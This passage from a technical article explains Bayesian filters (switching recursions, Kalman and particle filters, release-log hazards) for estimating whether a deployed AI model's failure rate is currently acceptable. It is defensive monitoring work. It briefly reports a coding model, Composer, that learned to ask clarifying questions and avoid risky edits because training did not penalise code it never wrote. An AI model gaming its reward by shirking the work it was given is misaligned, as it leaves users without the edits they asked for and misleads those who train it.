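The hazards can now depend on how long the segment has lasted. If $g_s(d)$ is the prior probability that a segment in state $s$ lasts exactly $d$ batches, and $G_s(d)$ the probability that it lasts at most $d$, then the hazard after $d$ batches is

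$$h_s(d) = \frac{g_s(d)}{1-G_s(d-1)}.$$

The constant hazards used so far come from geometric durations. If an operator instead thought a fix was equally likely to take any number of days from one to seven, the recovery hazard would be 1/7 after one day, 1/2 after six and 1 after seven. A hazard of 1 is dangerous because it rules out faults longer than seven days. It would be wiser to leave some probability for them.

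When batch $t+1$ arrives, each existing segment either continues or ends. The weight of a segment that continues is

$$\tilde q_{t+1}(r,s) = w^{(r,s)}_{t+1}\,\bigl\{1-h_s(t-r)\bigr\}\,q_t(r,s),$$

which is its old weight, times the probability that it didn't end, times the probability $w$ that it would produce the new count. A segment that ends hands its weight to a new one in the opposite state:

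$$\tilde q_{t+1}(t,0) = w^{(t,0)}_{t+1}\sum_{r} h_1(t-r)\,q_t(r,1), \qquad
\tilde q_{t+1}(t,1) = w^{(t,1)}_{t+1}\sum_{r} h_0(t-r)\,q_t(r,0).$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the new probabilities. The predict, multiply and normalise steps are the same as before, applied to a longer list of possibilities.

The recursion resembles the one that Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, used to estimate the time since the last change in a data stream. Their model gives every segment new parameters, so it has no designated normal state. Ross adds an acceptable state that the process can return to.

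### The Beta-Binomial formulas

For counts of bad answers, the term $w$ has an exact formula. If the failure rate has a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution, the probability of $y$ bad answers in a batch of $N$ is

$$w = \binom{N}{y}\,\frac{B(y+a,\;N-y+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, available in any statistics library. The acceptable and bad states use this formula with different values of $a$ and $b$.

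For an acceptable segment, $a$ and $b$ come from the fixed reference. In the earlier example, with 50 bad answers among 5,000, $a = 51$ and $b = 4{,}951$. A model returns to the acceptable state when it again produces results compatible with that reference.

For a bad segment, $a$ and $b$ start at $a_1$ and $b_1$, the values in the prior for bad behaviour. The operator then adds one to $a$ for each bad answer since the segment began and one to $b$ for each good answer. The operator keeps separate totals for each possible start date, so a fault in March does not affect the estimated failure rate of a fault in June.

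Suppose the acceptable rate is known to be 1%, both hazards are 0.01, and the prior for bad behaviour has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. (That makes $a_1$ 3.9 and $b_1$ 191.1.) The first batch is normal and the next three contain ten bad answers each. After the fourth batch the weights are:

| Current segment | Probability |
|---|---|
| Acceptable since batch 1 | 41.1% |
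| Bad since batch 2 | 49.0% |
| Bad since batch 3 | 8.3% |
| Bad since batch 4 | 1.5% |
| Acceptable since batch 3, after an earlier fault | 0.02% |
| Acceptable since batch 4, after an earlier fault | 0.1% |

The three acceptable rows add up to a current-status probability of 41%. If the operator knew that the bad rate was 2%, the probability would already be down to 19%. The difference comes from not knowing the rate. The first batch of ten bad answers multiplies the odds of "bad" by only 3.7, because the prior spreads its probability over many rates that would rarely produce exactly ten. By the second batch, the segment's own data favour rates near 2%, and the multiplier rises to 5.4. It reaches 5.9 for the third batch and keeps rising towards 7.1.

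Uncertainty about the reference rate weakens the evidence a little more. When that rate is estimated from 5,000 answers instead of fixed at exactly 1%, ten bad answers from an acceptable model become 1.24 times as probable, so the first multiplier drops from 3.7 to 3.0.

Learning the bad rate also makes the probability recover slightly more slowly. In the example with ten bad days followed by a rollback, it passes one half on the fourth good batch instead of the third. This is because, under the hypothesis that the model is still bad, the first three good batches lower the estimated bad rate from 2.0% to about 1.8%, which makes good batches less strong evidence against that hypothesis.

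Ross's algorithm treats the first batch as certainly acceptable, whatever its results. That may be fine for a factory that has just finished its reference phase, but a developer who starts monitoring a new version on launch day might not want to assume it. *Bayesian detection of abnormal segments in multiple time series* (Bardwell and Fearnhead, 2014) develops a similar recursion to find stretches of DNA with an abnormal number of copies. It gives the first segment a probability of being abnormal equal to the long-run share of abnormal segments in the model. An operator could do the same with Ross's recursion by giving some initial weight to a bad segment starting at batch 1.

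The output describes only the present. An operator writing an incident report would also want to know when the fault began and ended, which later data help to establish. Bardwell and Fearnhead store the probabilities from every step, then work backwards from the last one, drawing complete histories in proportion to their probability. If the fault started on day 31 in 90% of the histories drawn, the probability of that start date given all the data would be about 90%.

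### The computing cost

After $t$ batches there are up to $2t-1$ combinations of start date and state, so $T$ batches require at most $T^2$ updates in total. For a year of daily batches that is about 133,000 calculations, which any laptop can do in moments. Hourly batches would take 77 million, which is still manageable. Updating after every answer, at 500 answers a day, would take 33 billion in the first year, so it makes sense to group the answers.

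If the hazards are constant, all acceptable segments have the same hazard and the same predictive formula, so their start dates don't matter and the operator can merge the segments into one number. Only the bad segments need separate entries.

For longer streams, most of the possible start dates on the list contribute very little. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the list once its total probability falls below a threshold such as one in ten thousand. The average computation per batch then depends on the typical length of a segment instead of the length of the whole record. In their DNA work, Bardwell and Fearnhead keep every possibility above a chosen probability and randomly thin out the rest. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (2009) describes this kind of thinning as substantially reducing computation with negligible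 error. Thinning also makes the total computation proportional to the length of the stream. Ross offers a similar approximation but uses the exact recursion in the simulations of recoverable processes, where the sequences were only 200 observations long. A monitor that runs once a day probably won't need the approximations for years.

### Ross's defect-rate illustration

Ross demonstrates the recursion on a simulated production line with 500 items per batch. The defect rate is 1% for the first 50 batches, 1.5% for the next 50, 1% again for another 50 and 2% for the last 50. Ross treats the acceptable rate as known, uses the same prior for bad behaviour as above, and assumes that segments in either state last 100 batches on average. The alarm is on whenever the current-status probability is below 0.5, a threshold Ross chose only for illustration.

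The first alarm came at batch 61, 11 batches into the first fault. It lasted until batch 115, 15 batches after the fault ended. The second alarm came at batch 153, only three batches into the second fault.

The gap between 11 batches and three is mostly due to the size of the faults. A typical batch at 2% multiplies the odds of "bad" by about 7, but a typical batch at 1.5% multiplies them by only 1.7. Even an operator who knew the bad rate was 1.5% would need about six average bad batches to raise the alarm and seven average good ones to clear it. Ross's filter had to learn the rate from noisy data, so it's not surprising that it took about twice as long.

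This was one simulated sequence, so the exact delays depend partly on chance. It does show that the recursion can clear an alarm after a recovery and then catch a second fault, which the single-change model can't do. For an AI developer, the slow response to the 1.5% fault is probably the more useful result. At one batch a day, a patch that raised harmful compliance by half would have been live for a week and a half before the alarm.

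About 14% of the prior in this illustration lies below 1%, so some failure rates count as "bad" even though they are better than the reference. An operator shouldn't copy this flaw, and the section on priors explains how to avoid it.

### When a repair only half works

In Ross's model, only an acceptable segment can follow a bad one. Ross says direct moves from one bad state to another would need extra structure, and leaves them out. This omission is significant for deployed AI models because developers often ship a patch that reduces a problem without removing it.

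Suppose a model with an acceptable rate of 1% has been giving 5% bad answers for ten batches. A patch then lowers the rate to 2%, which is still double what it should be. With the same prior and hazards as before, and ten bad answers in every batch after the patch, Ross's recursion gives these probabilities that the model is acceptable:

| Batches since the patch | Ross's recursion: acceptable now |
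|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 5 | 11% |

For two batches the monitor would report a probable recovery that hasn't happened. At first, only two explanations for the new results have much probability, the old fault at about 5% and the reference at 1%. Ten bad answers in 500 fit both poorly, but they fit 1% much better. The correct explanation is a new fault at 2%, but the monitor allows a new fault only after a period of acceptable behaviour, and this explanation takes a few batches to gain enough probability.

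Bardwell and Fearnhead's recursion does allow one abnormal segment to follow another. If half of all bad episodes led straight into a different bad episode, the probability in this example would never rise above 9%. The formulas need only a small change, so that when a bad segment ends, part of its weight goes to a new bad segment and the rest to an acceptable one. An operator who expects partial fixes should make that change. They could also wait for several good batches after a patch before declaring the problem solved, which is sensible anyway.

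### Related calculations on language models

Song, Li and Liu (2026) used a two-state filter to answer a different question about language models. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, they followed a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems and estimated, before it finished, whether its final answer would be right. The hidden states were high and low reliability. The evidence came from signals such as self-correcting phrases in the text or patterns in the network's internal activity.

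The results were mixed. On the hardest problems in the MATH-500 test set, with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the text signals raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by 11 percentage points over the best standard baseline. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, every version of the filter ranked answers worse than the baseline did, though the simplest version gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average did.

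Song and colleagues call their own statistical model misspecified because the filter treats every observation as new evidence, even though each one covers all the text so far and largely repeats the one before. A monitor that collects fresh answers for each batch avoids this overlap, but groups of similar prompts cause a milder version of the same problem.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes Beta-Binomial updates to track the quality of a language model's answers in production, topic by topic. It uses a rolling window of recent data and does not define a fixed acceptable state to which the model could return. For each topic, it also compares whether one quality level or two separate levels better explain the last two windows, which tests only whether quality has changed. The paper checks its estimator on a fixed dataset and leaves testing the drift rules on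 production data to future work.

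## Computing the probability when behaviour drifts gradually

The switching filter assumes that a model stays in one condition for a while and then moves abruptly to another. Some deployed models change in smaller, more frequent steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the training didn't penalise it for code it never wrote. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply, but the team caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

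When a model goes through up to thirty-odd versions a week, looking for the one that broke it makes little sense. Ross's second method therefore drops the two states and lets the true rate move a little at every step. The operator computes the probability that the rate is currently inside the acceptable region.

### A rate that moves at every step

The method uses a state-space model, which has one equation for how the hidden quantity moves and another for how the data depend on it. For a failure rate $\theta_t$, Ross works with the log-odds

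$$z_t = \log\frac{\theta_t}{1-\theta_t},$$

and assumes

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,\quad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad\qquad y_t \sim \text{Binomial}(N,\theta_t).$$

The first equation is a random walk in which each step is as likely to go up as down and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The walk is on the log-odds scale, so it can take any value while the rate stays between 0 and 1. In the second equation, the number of bad answers in a batch of $N$ depends only on the current rate.

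Ross uses $\sigma = 0.08$. For a rare failure, a typical step changes the rate by about 8% of its value, for example from 1% to 1.08%. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the rate typically changes by a factor of only about 1.5 over 30 batches.

With an acceptable region $A$, the current-status probability is now

$$p_t = P(\theta_t \in A \mid y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

This formula contains no reference rate. The reference phase only supplies the starting distribution for $\theta$. After that, the operator judges the model against the limit.

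### One step of the Kalman filter

If both equations are linear and all the randomness is normally distributed, the Kalman filter gives the exact answer, as *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in the nimble R Package* (2017) explains. Ross's first experiment meets these conditions. It tracks a score that should be near zero, such as an average quality rating measured relative to the reference. The score's drift per step has a standard deviation of 0.08, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the acceptable region runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

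After each observation, the filter's output is a normal distribution for the true score, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. To update it, the operator first widens the distribution to allow for drift since the last observation, so that its variance becomes $V = s^2 + 0.08^2$. They then move the mean part of the way towards the new observation $y$:

$$K = \frac{V}{V + 0.15^2}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + K(y-m), \qquad s^2_{\text{new}} = (1-K)V.$$

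The fraction $K$ is the Kalman gain. It is large when the operator is unsure of the current score and small when the observations are noisy.

The standard deviation doesn't depend on what the observations turn out to be, and within about five steps it settles close to 0.096. Suppose the current estimate is 0.40. The limit is then just over one standard deviation away, and the probability that the score is acceptable is 85%. Allowing for drift raises the variance from 0.0092 to 0.0156, which gives a gain of 0.41. If the next observation is 0.60, the estimate moves to $0.40 + 0.41 \times 0.20 = 0.48$, and the probability falls to 57%. Other observations would have had these effects:

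| Next observation | New estimate | Probability of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 97% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 57% |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 25% |

An observation of 0.60 is outside the region, but with this much measurement error it is weak evidence that the true score is outside too. A second 0.60 in a row would lower the probability to 38%.

*A Bayesian Scheme to Detect Changes in the Mean* (Tsiamyrtzis and Hawkins, 2002) shows that once the gain has settled, the estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average. Quality engineers have plotted such averages on control charts since the 1950s. Here the latest observation has 41% of the weight, the one before it 24% and the one before that 14%. The Bayesian version derives those weights from the drift and the noise, and converts the average into a probability.

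### Adding occasional jumps

Tsiamyrtzis and Hawkins were interested in processes that wear out gradually but also suffer shocks. In their model the quantity drifts as before, and at each step there is also a probability $p$ of a jump of size $\delta$:

$$\theta_t = \begin{cases}\theta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ \theta_{t-1} + \delta + \varepsilon_t & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

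(Their paper uses $p$ for the probability of no jump. The version here follows Ross.)

Tsiamyrtzis and Hawkins give the example of a laboratory that measured the cholesterol in a stored control sample every week. The sample deteriorated with age, and the laboratory had to replace it once its true cholesterol level passed 150 mg/dL. For eight weeks the calculation gave a high probability that the level was below the limit. The ninth reading suggested that the level was getting close to the limit, and the tenth that it had crossed it. The conclusions hardly changed when Tsiamyrtzis and Hawkins varied the starting level or the size and probability of the jumps, but they were sensitive to the variances of the drift and the measurement error. An operator counting bad answers can estimate the measurement error variance more easily, because the batch size largely determines it if the prompts are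 independent.

Allowing for jumps matters with AI models because a random walk with small steps is slow to follow a sudden change. Suppose the limit on bad answers is 2%, and a faulty patch raises a model's rate from 5 in 500 to 15 in 500. With $\sigma = 0.08$ and no jumps, the probability that the rate is acceptable takes about three batches to fall below one half. With the switching filter and the priors from Ross's defect-rate illustration, it takes one batch.

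Including jumps soon makes the exact answer unmanageable. Each step either had a jump or didn't, so after $n$ steps the distribution is a mixture of $2^n$ normal distributions, or about a billion after 30 batches. A later version, in *Bayesian startup phase mean monitoring of an autocorrelated process* (Tsiamyrtzis and Hawkins, 2010), allows jumps of random size in both directions.

### The particle filter

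Counts of rare failures don't suit the Kalman filter either. A batch with no bad answers has an observed log-odds of minus infinity, and a model with a 1% failure rate produces such a batch more than a third of the time if the operator sends 100 prompts. Ross instead uses a particle filter, which represents the distribution by a large number of guesses, called particles. Each particle is one possible value of the current failure rate, with a weight. For every batch, the operator's software does the following:

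1. It moves each particle by a random step of the kind the model assumes. To include jumps, it gives each particle a small chance of jumping as well.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new count if that particle's rate were the true one.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It adds up the weights of the particles inside the acceptable region. The total is the current-status probability.
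5. If a few particles have most of the weight, it draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that likely values get copied and unlikely ones disappear.

Four particles are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that after the random step they are at 1%, 1.5%, 2.5% and 4%, with equal weights, and the next batch has 5 bad answers in 500:

| Particle's failure rate | Weight before | Weight after |
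|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 60% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 37% |
| 2.5% | 25% | 3% |
| 4% | 25% | 0.01% |

With a 2% limit, the probability of being acceptable rises from 50% to 97%. The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is now about two, meaning the four particles are equivalent to only about two equally weighted ones. In the experiment with the drifting score, Ross resampled whenever the effective sample size fell below half the number of particles.

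That experiment also measures accuracy, because the Kalman filter gives the exact probability. Over 200 simulated sequences, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the probability was 0.010 with 500 particles, 0.0049 with 2,000 and 0.0032 with 5,000. With 5,000 particles, 95% of the errors were below 0.007, though the worst was 0.07. So the random error is usually negligible, but an operator shouldn't give much weight to a probability being only a point or two below the alarm threshold.

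The check does not test whether the random walk describes the process well. Ross's simulated score did not follow a random walk, but rose steadily to 0.9, stayed there and then fell steadily back. A filter designed for steps in either direction always lags behind a steady trend, in theory by about 1.4 observations here. Ross's results were close to this. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the alarm turned on 1.45 observations after the score left the region and turned off 1.56 observations after it returned.

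A lag like this can be hard to notice from the data. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) simulated a robot whose particle filter ignored a small steady drift in its movement. The estimated position trailed the real one, but a sequential check for such mismatches raised an alarm in only 3 of 20 runs at the baseline drift. An operator who expects a trend, for instance because training keeps shifting behaviour in one direction, could add a slope to the statistical model as a second hidden quantity.

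For a single rate, the operator can divide the log-odds scale into a few hundred narrow intervals and update the probability of each. This avoids the random error that comes with particles. *A closed-form filter for binary time series* (2019) derives exact formulas for a closely related model, which uses the normal distribution instead of log-odds to convert the hidden state into a probability. Particles are more useful for tracking several rates at once.

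### A failure rate that drifts past its limit

Ross's second experiment is the closest to monitoring a deployed model. Each batch has 500 items, and the limit on the failure rate is 2%. The true failure rate is 1% for the first 50 batches, climbs steadily to 4% by batch 110, stays there until batch 150 and returns to 1% by batch 200. It is above the limit from batch 71 to batch 183.

Ross chose the alarm threshold by simulation, aiming for about one false-alarm episode in 200 batches at a steady, acceptable rate. With 5,000 particles the threshold came out at 98.5%. Fixed thresholds of 50% and 10% gave quite different results on the same data:

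| Alarm threshold | Average delay after the rate passes 2% | Alarms per run that began before then |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.03 batches | 1.59 |
| 50% | 2.9 batches | 0.26 |
| 10% | 9.0 batches | 0.006 |

The delay of 0.03 batches is somewhat misleading, because in nearly every run the alarm was already on when the failure rate became unacceptable. When the rate is steady at 1%, the probability that it is below 2% is usually above 99.9%, so a small drop in that probability takes it below the 98.5% threshold. A normal approximation suggests that the alarm comes on when the estimated rate reaches about 1.4%. The true rate passed 1.4% at batch 58, thirteen batches before it passed the 2% limit.

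The same threshold explains the slow recovery. The alarm turned off an average of about 12 batches after the rate had returned to the acceptable region, because the estimate had to fall to about 1.4% again and the true rate took more than nine batches to get there. This average is an underestimate because the simulation ended at batch 200 and the 5% of runs in which the alarm was still on were left out.

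Strictly speaking, the alarms before batch 71 were false, since the rate was still acceptable. But many of them came while the rate was rising towards the limit, and most developers would welcome that warning. The slow recovery is a bigger problem, because a team that has rolled back a bad update would wait nearly two weeks, at one batch a day, for confirmation. The team could instead look at the probability itself, which passes 50% well before it reaches 98.5%.

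### How much drift to assume

The value of $\sigma$ determines how much weight the filter gives to recent data. For a failure rate near 1% and batches of 500, the latest batch gets about 4% of the weight if $\sigma$ is 0.02, 16% if it is 0.08 and 48% if it is 0.3. If $\sigma$ is too small, the estimate responds slowly to real changes, and if it is too large, the estimate fluctuates with noise.

Estimating $\sigma$ from past results takes a long record. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 short tests on 16 commercial models, most of them every day, for two weeks in August 2026. Scores moved enough from day to day to change the models' ranking, with no consistent trend for any model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release, but chance could explain much of the movement. With 100 independent questions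 and 70% accuracy, the standard error of one day's score is about 4.6 percentage points, although repeating the same questions every day makes it smaller.

Separating drift from noise is even harder for rare failures. With Ross's settings and a rate near 1%, drift accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the difference between one day's log-odds and the next. Two weeks of data are not enough to detect drift that small. It is probably better to decide how far the rate could plausibly move in a month, derive the daily drift from that, and then see how the probability changes when the daily drift is halved or doubled.

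The amount of drift also doesn't have to be constant. In *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the log-odds random walk to language models during reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. They tracked the model's success rate on each problem to choose ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. They made the variance of each step of the walk proportional to how far the latest training update had moved the model's weights, so a large update made every estimate less certain.

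The filter's predicted success rates differed from the observed ones by about 0.15 on average, compared with about 0.40 for an earlier method that assumed a fixed success rate and gradually discounted old results. Each observed rate came from only eight attempts, so even a perfect prediction would be off by about 0.14 on average for a problem the model solves half the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's advantage, because the earlier method adds randomness to its predictions by design. In a separate test on a small model, replacing the variable drift with a constant lowered the final accuracy by 1.2 points.

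This is good evidence that the random walk can follow a real language model while training changes it. But those success rates were mostly far from 0% and 100%, and the model was changing quickly. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the filter accurately estimates the probability that a rare failure's rate is below a fixed limit.

### Several behaviours at once

To track several behaviours together, the operator gives each particle a separate rate for each behaviour. The current-status probability is then the total weight of the particles whose rates are all within their limits. This can be much lower than the probability for any single behaviour, which an operator who monitors each behaviour separately could easily miss. For example, if ten behaviours each have a 95% probability of being within their limits, and the uncertainties are independent, the probability that all ten are is about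 60%.

*Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) includes a neuroscience example that can serve as a template. It has several counts out of 50, each with its own log-odds, and the log-odds move independently. Letting them move together would be more realistic for an AI model, since an update that makes the model more cautious tends to reduce harmful compliance and increase refusals of harmless requests.

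Ross's example with several variables uses 11 chemical measurements of white wine. Wines that tasters scored 7 for quality count as acceptable, and those scored 6 count as degraded. The hidden quantity is the current average of each measurement. The acceptable region is an ellipsoid centred on the averages for 440 reference wines and shaped to account for how the measurements vary together. Ross sized it to contain 95% of the averages of ten-wine blocks drawn from a second group of good wines.

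Each test sequence had 50 good wines, then 50 degraded ones, then 50 more good ones. The monitor missed the degraded stretch in 3% of 1,000 sequences. In the rest, it took an average of 16.6 wines to raise an alarm and 1.6 to clear it after the good wines returned. It averaged 0.13 false-alarm episodes per sequence during the first 50 wines.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the wines, as Ross points out, have no natural order, so the sequences contain sudden switches between two groups and no real drift. Ross also used the good test wines to set the alarm threshold, so the false-alarm figure is not fully independent.

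The true average of the degraded wines was probably inside the acceptable region. Only 37% of ten-wine averages from the degraded group fell outside it, whereas if the group's true average were outside an ellipsoid, ordinary symmetric scatter would put at least half of them outside too. If so, the alarm worked because the estimate was uncertain enough to put a lot of probability outside the region, and a monitor with unlimited data would eventually have classed the degraded wines as acceptable. Ross had based the region's size on the scatter of small samples, which need not match what a wine drinker would tolerate.

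For AI behaviours, the operator should set the limits first, then collect enough data to test them. With an ellipsoid, a large improvement also counts as unacceptable, so a box with an upper limit for each kind of failure is a better choice.

More variables also make the particle filter less efficient. In the wine experiment, 5,000 particles had an effective sample size of about 1,600 on average, compared with about 3,300 for the single drifting rate, and Ross's software resampled at 86% of the steps instead of 19%. Tracking a dozen behaviours is feasible, but an operator tracking fifty would need a more sophisticated method or would have to split them into several smaller groups.

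### Gradual drift or separate releases?

Changes between model generations are too large to treat as small random steps. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that trustworthiness test scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between successive generations of open chat models, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. A fall from 80% to 72% is more than five times the size of a typical step with $\sigma = 0.08$. The switching filter, or a random walk with jumps, describes such releases better.

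But the overall failure rate can drift even if nobody changes the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. If misrouted requests failed 20% of the time and the others 1%, the overall failure rate would have risen from about 1.2% to 4%, passing through the values in between. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the degradation users were reporting.

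Whether a change looks gradual can also depend on what the observer knows. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made its coding product worse in March and April 2026. The company could identify exactly when each one started and ended. To users, the changes looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because they affected different parts of the traffic at different times. The switching filter suits a developer who has those dates, while tracking the rate might work better for an outside auditor who has only test results.

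Tracking also handles a partly successful patch better than Ross's switching recursion, which can treat it as a full recovery. The random walk allows the failure rate to move from any value to any other, so if a patch lowers the rate from 5% to 3%, the estimate settles near 3% and the probability of meeting a 2% limit stays low.

When testing stops, the probability of being acceptable falls more slowly under the random walk than under the switching filter. With a limit of 2%, an estimated rate of 1% and Ross's drift, it falls to about 93% after 30 untested batches and 80% after 100. The switching filter, with hazards of 0.01, gave 77% and 57%. The gap comes entirely from the methods' assumptions. The random walk allows only slow movement away from the last estimate, while the switching filter allows a serious fault on any day. The slower decline is probably too optimistic for a model that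 its developer patches every week.

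## Using the release log: fine-tunes, patches and rollbacks

A factory machine usually breaks at a moment nobody notices, so a constant hazard is a fair description of what its operator knows. The developer of an AI model knows a lot more, because the release log shows when each patch went live. A filter with a constant hazard of 0.01 per day doesn't use this information, and sets the chance of a change at 1% both on the day of a major fine-tune and on a day with no release.

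In Ross's recursion, the hazard can depend on how long the current state has lasted, but not on what the operator has just done to the process. The extension below adds that dependence. It isn't part of Ross's paper, and nobody appears to have tested it on a deployed model.

### Two probabilities for each log entry

For each kind of log entry, the operator chooses two numbers: the probability $u$ that the update ends the current state, and the probability $v$ that the new state is acceptable. If the model was acceptable with probability $p$ before the update, then before any new test results the probability is

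$$\hat p = (1-u)\,p + u\,v .$$

Suppose the update is a fine-tune meant to improve coding, with $u = 25\%$ and $v = 20\%$. Three in four such updates don't affect the rate of bad answers, and most of the others make it worse. The chance of harming an acceptable model is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$. If the probability that the model is acceptable was 99% before the update, it falls to 79% when the update goes live. In the 500-prompt example, where the known rates are 1% and 2%, one batch with five bad answers raises the probability to 95%, and a second such batch raises it to 99%.

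For a rollback, the operator might set both numbers to 95%, which gives the rollback about a 90% chance of working. After a long run of bad batches, logging the rollback raises the probability that the model is behaving acceptably from almost zero to 90%, and one later batch with five bad answers raises it to 98%.

This table repeats the earlier example, with a faulty patch before day 31 and a rollback before day 41. The last column treats the patch as an ordinary update and uses a hazard of 0.001 in each direction on days without a log entry:

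| Day | Log entry | Bad answers | Constant hazards | With the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | | 5 | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 31 | Patch | 10 | 92% | 36% |
| 32 | | 10 | 58% | 7% |
| 33 | | 10 | 16% | 1% |
| 41 | Rollback | 5 | 5% | 98% |
| 42 | | 5 | 24% | 99.5% |

With the log, one bad batch is enough to bring the probability below one half and one good batch is enough to bring it back, whereas with constant hazards it took three of each. The log also helps to identify the cause. If the model is bad on day 33, the constant-hazard filter gives a 70% probability that the fault began on day 31, and using the log raises this to over 99%.

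The faster response is reliable only if the two numbers are accurate. Suppose the rollback fails and the model keeps giving ten bad answers a day. The estimated probability that it is behaving acceptably is still 57% after the first batch, then drops to 16% after the second. An operator who had given the rollback a 99% chance of working would see 93% and then 66%, and would need a third bad batch to conclude that it had failed.

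The hazard should also stay above zero on days with no log entry, because the log may be incomplete. Hardware fails, and suppliers change components without telling anyone. With a hazard of zero, every good batch would make an unlogged fault harder to detect. After thirty good batches, it would take about 25 bad ones to bring the probability of acceptable behavior below one half, compared with four at a hazard of 0.001.

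### When a patch replaces one fault with another

To add the log to Ross's full recursion, the operator changes only the step that follows a log entry. If the entry falls between batches $t$ and $t+1$, the weight of each existing segment becomes

$$\tilde q_{t+1}(r,s) = w^{(r,s)}_{t+1}\,(1-u)\,q_t(r,s),$$

and the two possible new segments get the weights

$$\tilde q_{t+1}(t,0) = w^{(t,0)}_{t+1}\,u\,v, \qquad \tilde q_{t+1}(t,1) = w^{(t,1)}_{t+1}\,u\,(1-v).$$

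As before, the operator then divides by the total. On days without an entry, Ross's original recursion applies, with small background hazards.

The last formula allows the move from one bad state to another that Ross leaves out. In the earlier example of a patch that only half worked, lowering the rate of bad answers from 5% to 2%, Ross's recursion took the change for a recovery. Suppose the operator now logs the patch, with a 90% chance of ending the old fault and a 70% chance that the new state is acceptable. With ten bad answers in every batch after the patch, the probability of being acceptable is:

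| Batches since the patch | Ross's recursion, no log | Log, but no move from bad to bad | Log, with that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 98% | 39% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 98% | 2% |
| 4 | 42% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% | under 0.1% |

The middle column shows that adding the log without the extra move makes the mistake much worse, because the log makes the estimated probability of a full recovery high before the first batch arrives. An operator who uses a release log should therefore always allow for a failed patch.

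The drawback is that a patch that does work takes longer to confirm. With five bad answers per batch, the probability reaches 86% after one batch and only 89% after two. It rises slowly because the prior for bad behaviour in this example includes rates very close to 1%, which a few good batches can't rule out.

### Choosing the two probabilities

The best source for these numbers is the developer's own history. If 3 of the last 20 fine-tunes made harmful compliance worse, a flat prior gives the next one an 18% chance of doing so, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. That interval is wide, but good data soon reduce its effect. If the probability of acceptable behavior is 99% before the update, it falls to 94% at the low end of the interval and 63% at the high end when the update goes live. After two batches with five bad answers each, it rises to 99.7% and 97.5%, respectively.

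Each behaviour needs its own pair of numbers, because the same update can improve one and damage another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores for successive versions of its default chat model on deliberately difficult prompts in eight categories of disallowed content. The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant raised the scores in seven categories and left the eighth at 100%. The June update raised four and lowered three. The share of acceptable answers on sexual content rose from 84% to 99% in May, then fell to 97% in June and 91% with GPT-5.6 Sol in August. OpenAI counted only two of the August model's declines since June as statistically significant, those on gore and sexual content. A developer estimating $u$ should also test for significance, or it will count chance fluctuations as changes.

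Updates that bundle several changes are harder to assess. OpenAI's experience with sycophancy, described below, suggests that changes which look beneficial when tested separately can be harmful together. When counting past releases, it would therefore be better to treat each bundle as a single update.

### Pooling results by version

An exact rollback restores a version that the developer has already tested, so its old results are relevant again. A filter organised purely by time can't use them properly, because it treats the days after the rollback as a new segment. The thirty days of good results before the faulty patch affect its estimate only through the operator's choice of $v$.

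The operator can instead keep a running total for each version, adding each batch to the version that produced it. In the example, the launch version gave 150 bad answers in 15,000 before the patch. Suppose the failure rate must be at most 2%. If the operator starts from a flat prior and counts only results since the rollback, one batch with five bad answers gives a 94% probability that the version meets the limit. With the version's full record of 155 bad answers in 15,500, the estimated rate is 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.08 points, so the version almost certainly meets the limit.

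However, this assumes that the restored system really is the old one. Let $x$ be the probability that it is, $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the old version was acceptable according to its record, and $v_0$ a default for an untested version. The number to use for the rollback is then

$$v = x\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-x)\,v_0 .$$

$v$ is 95%, the figure used above, if the operator is 90% sure of an exact match, the old version's record is nearly perfect, and an untested version has a 50% chance of being acceptable.

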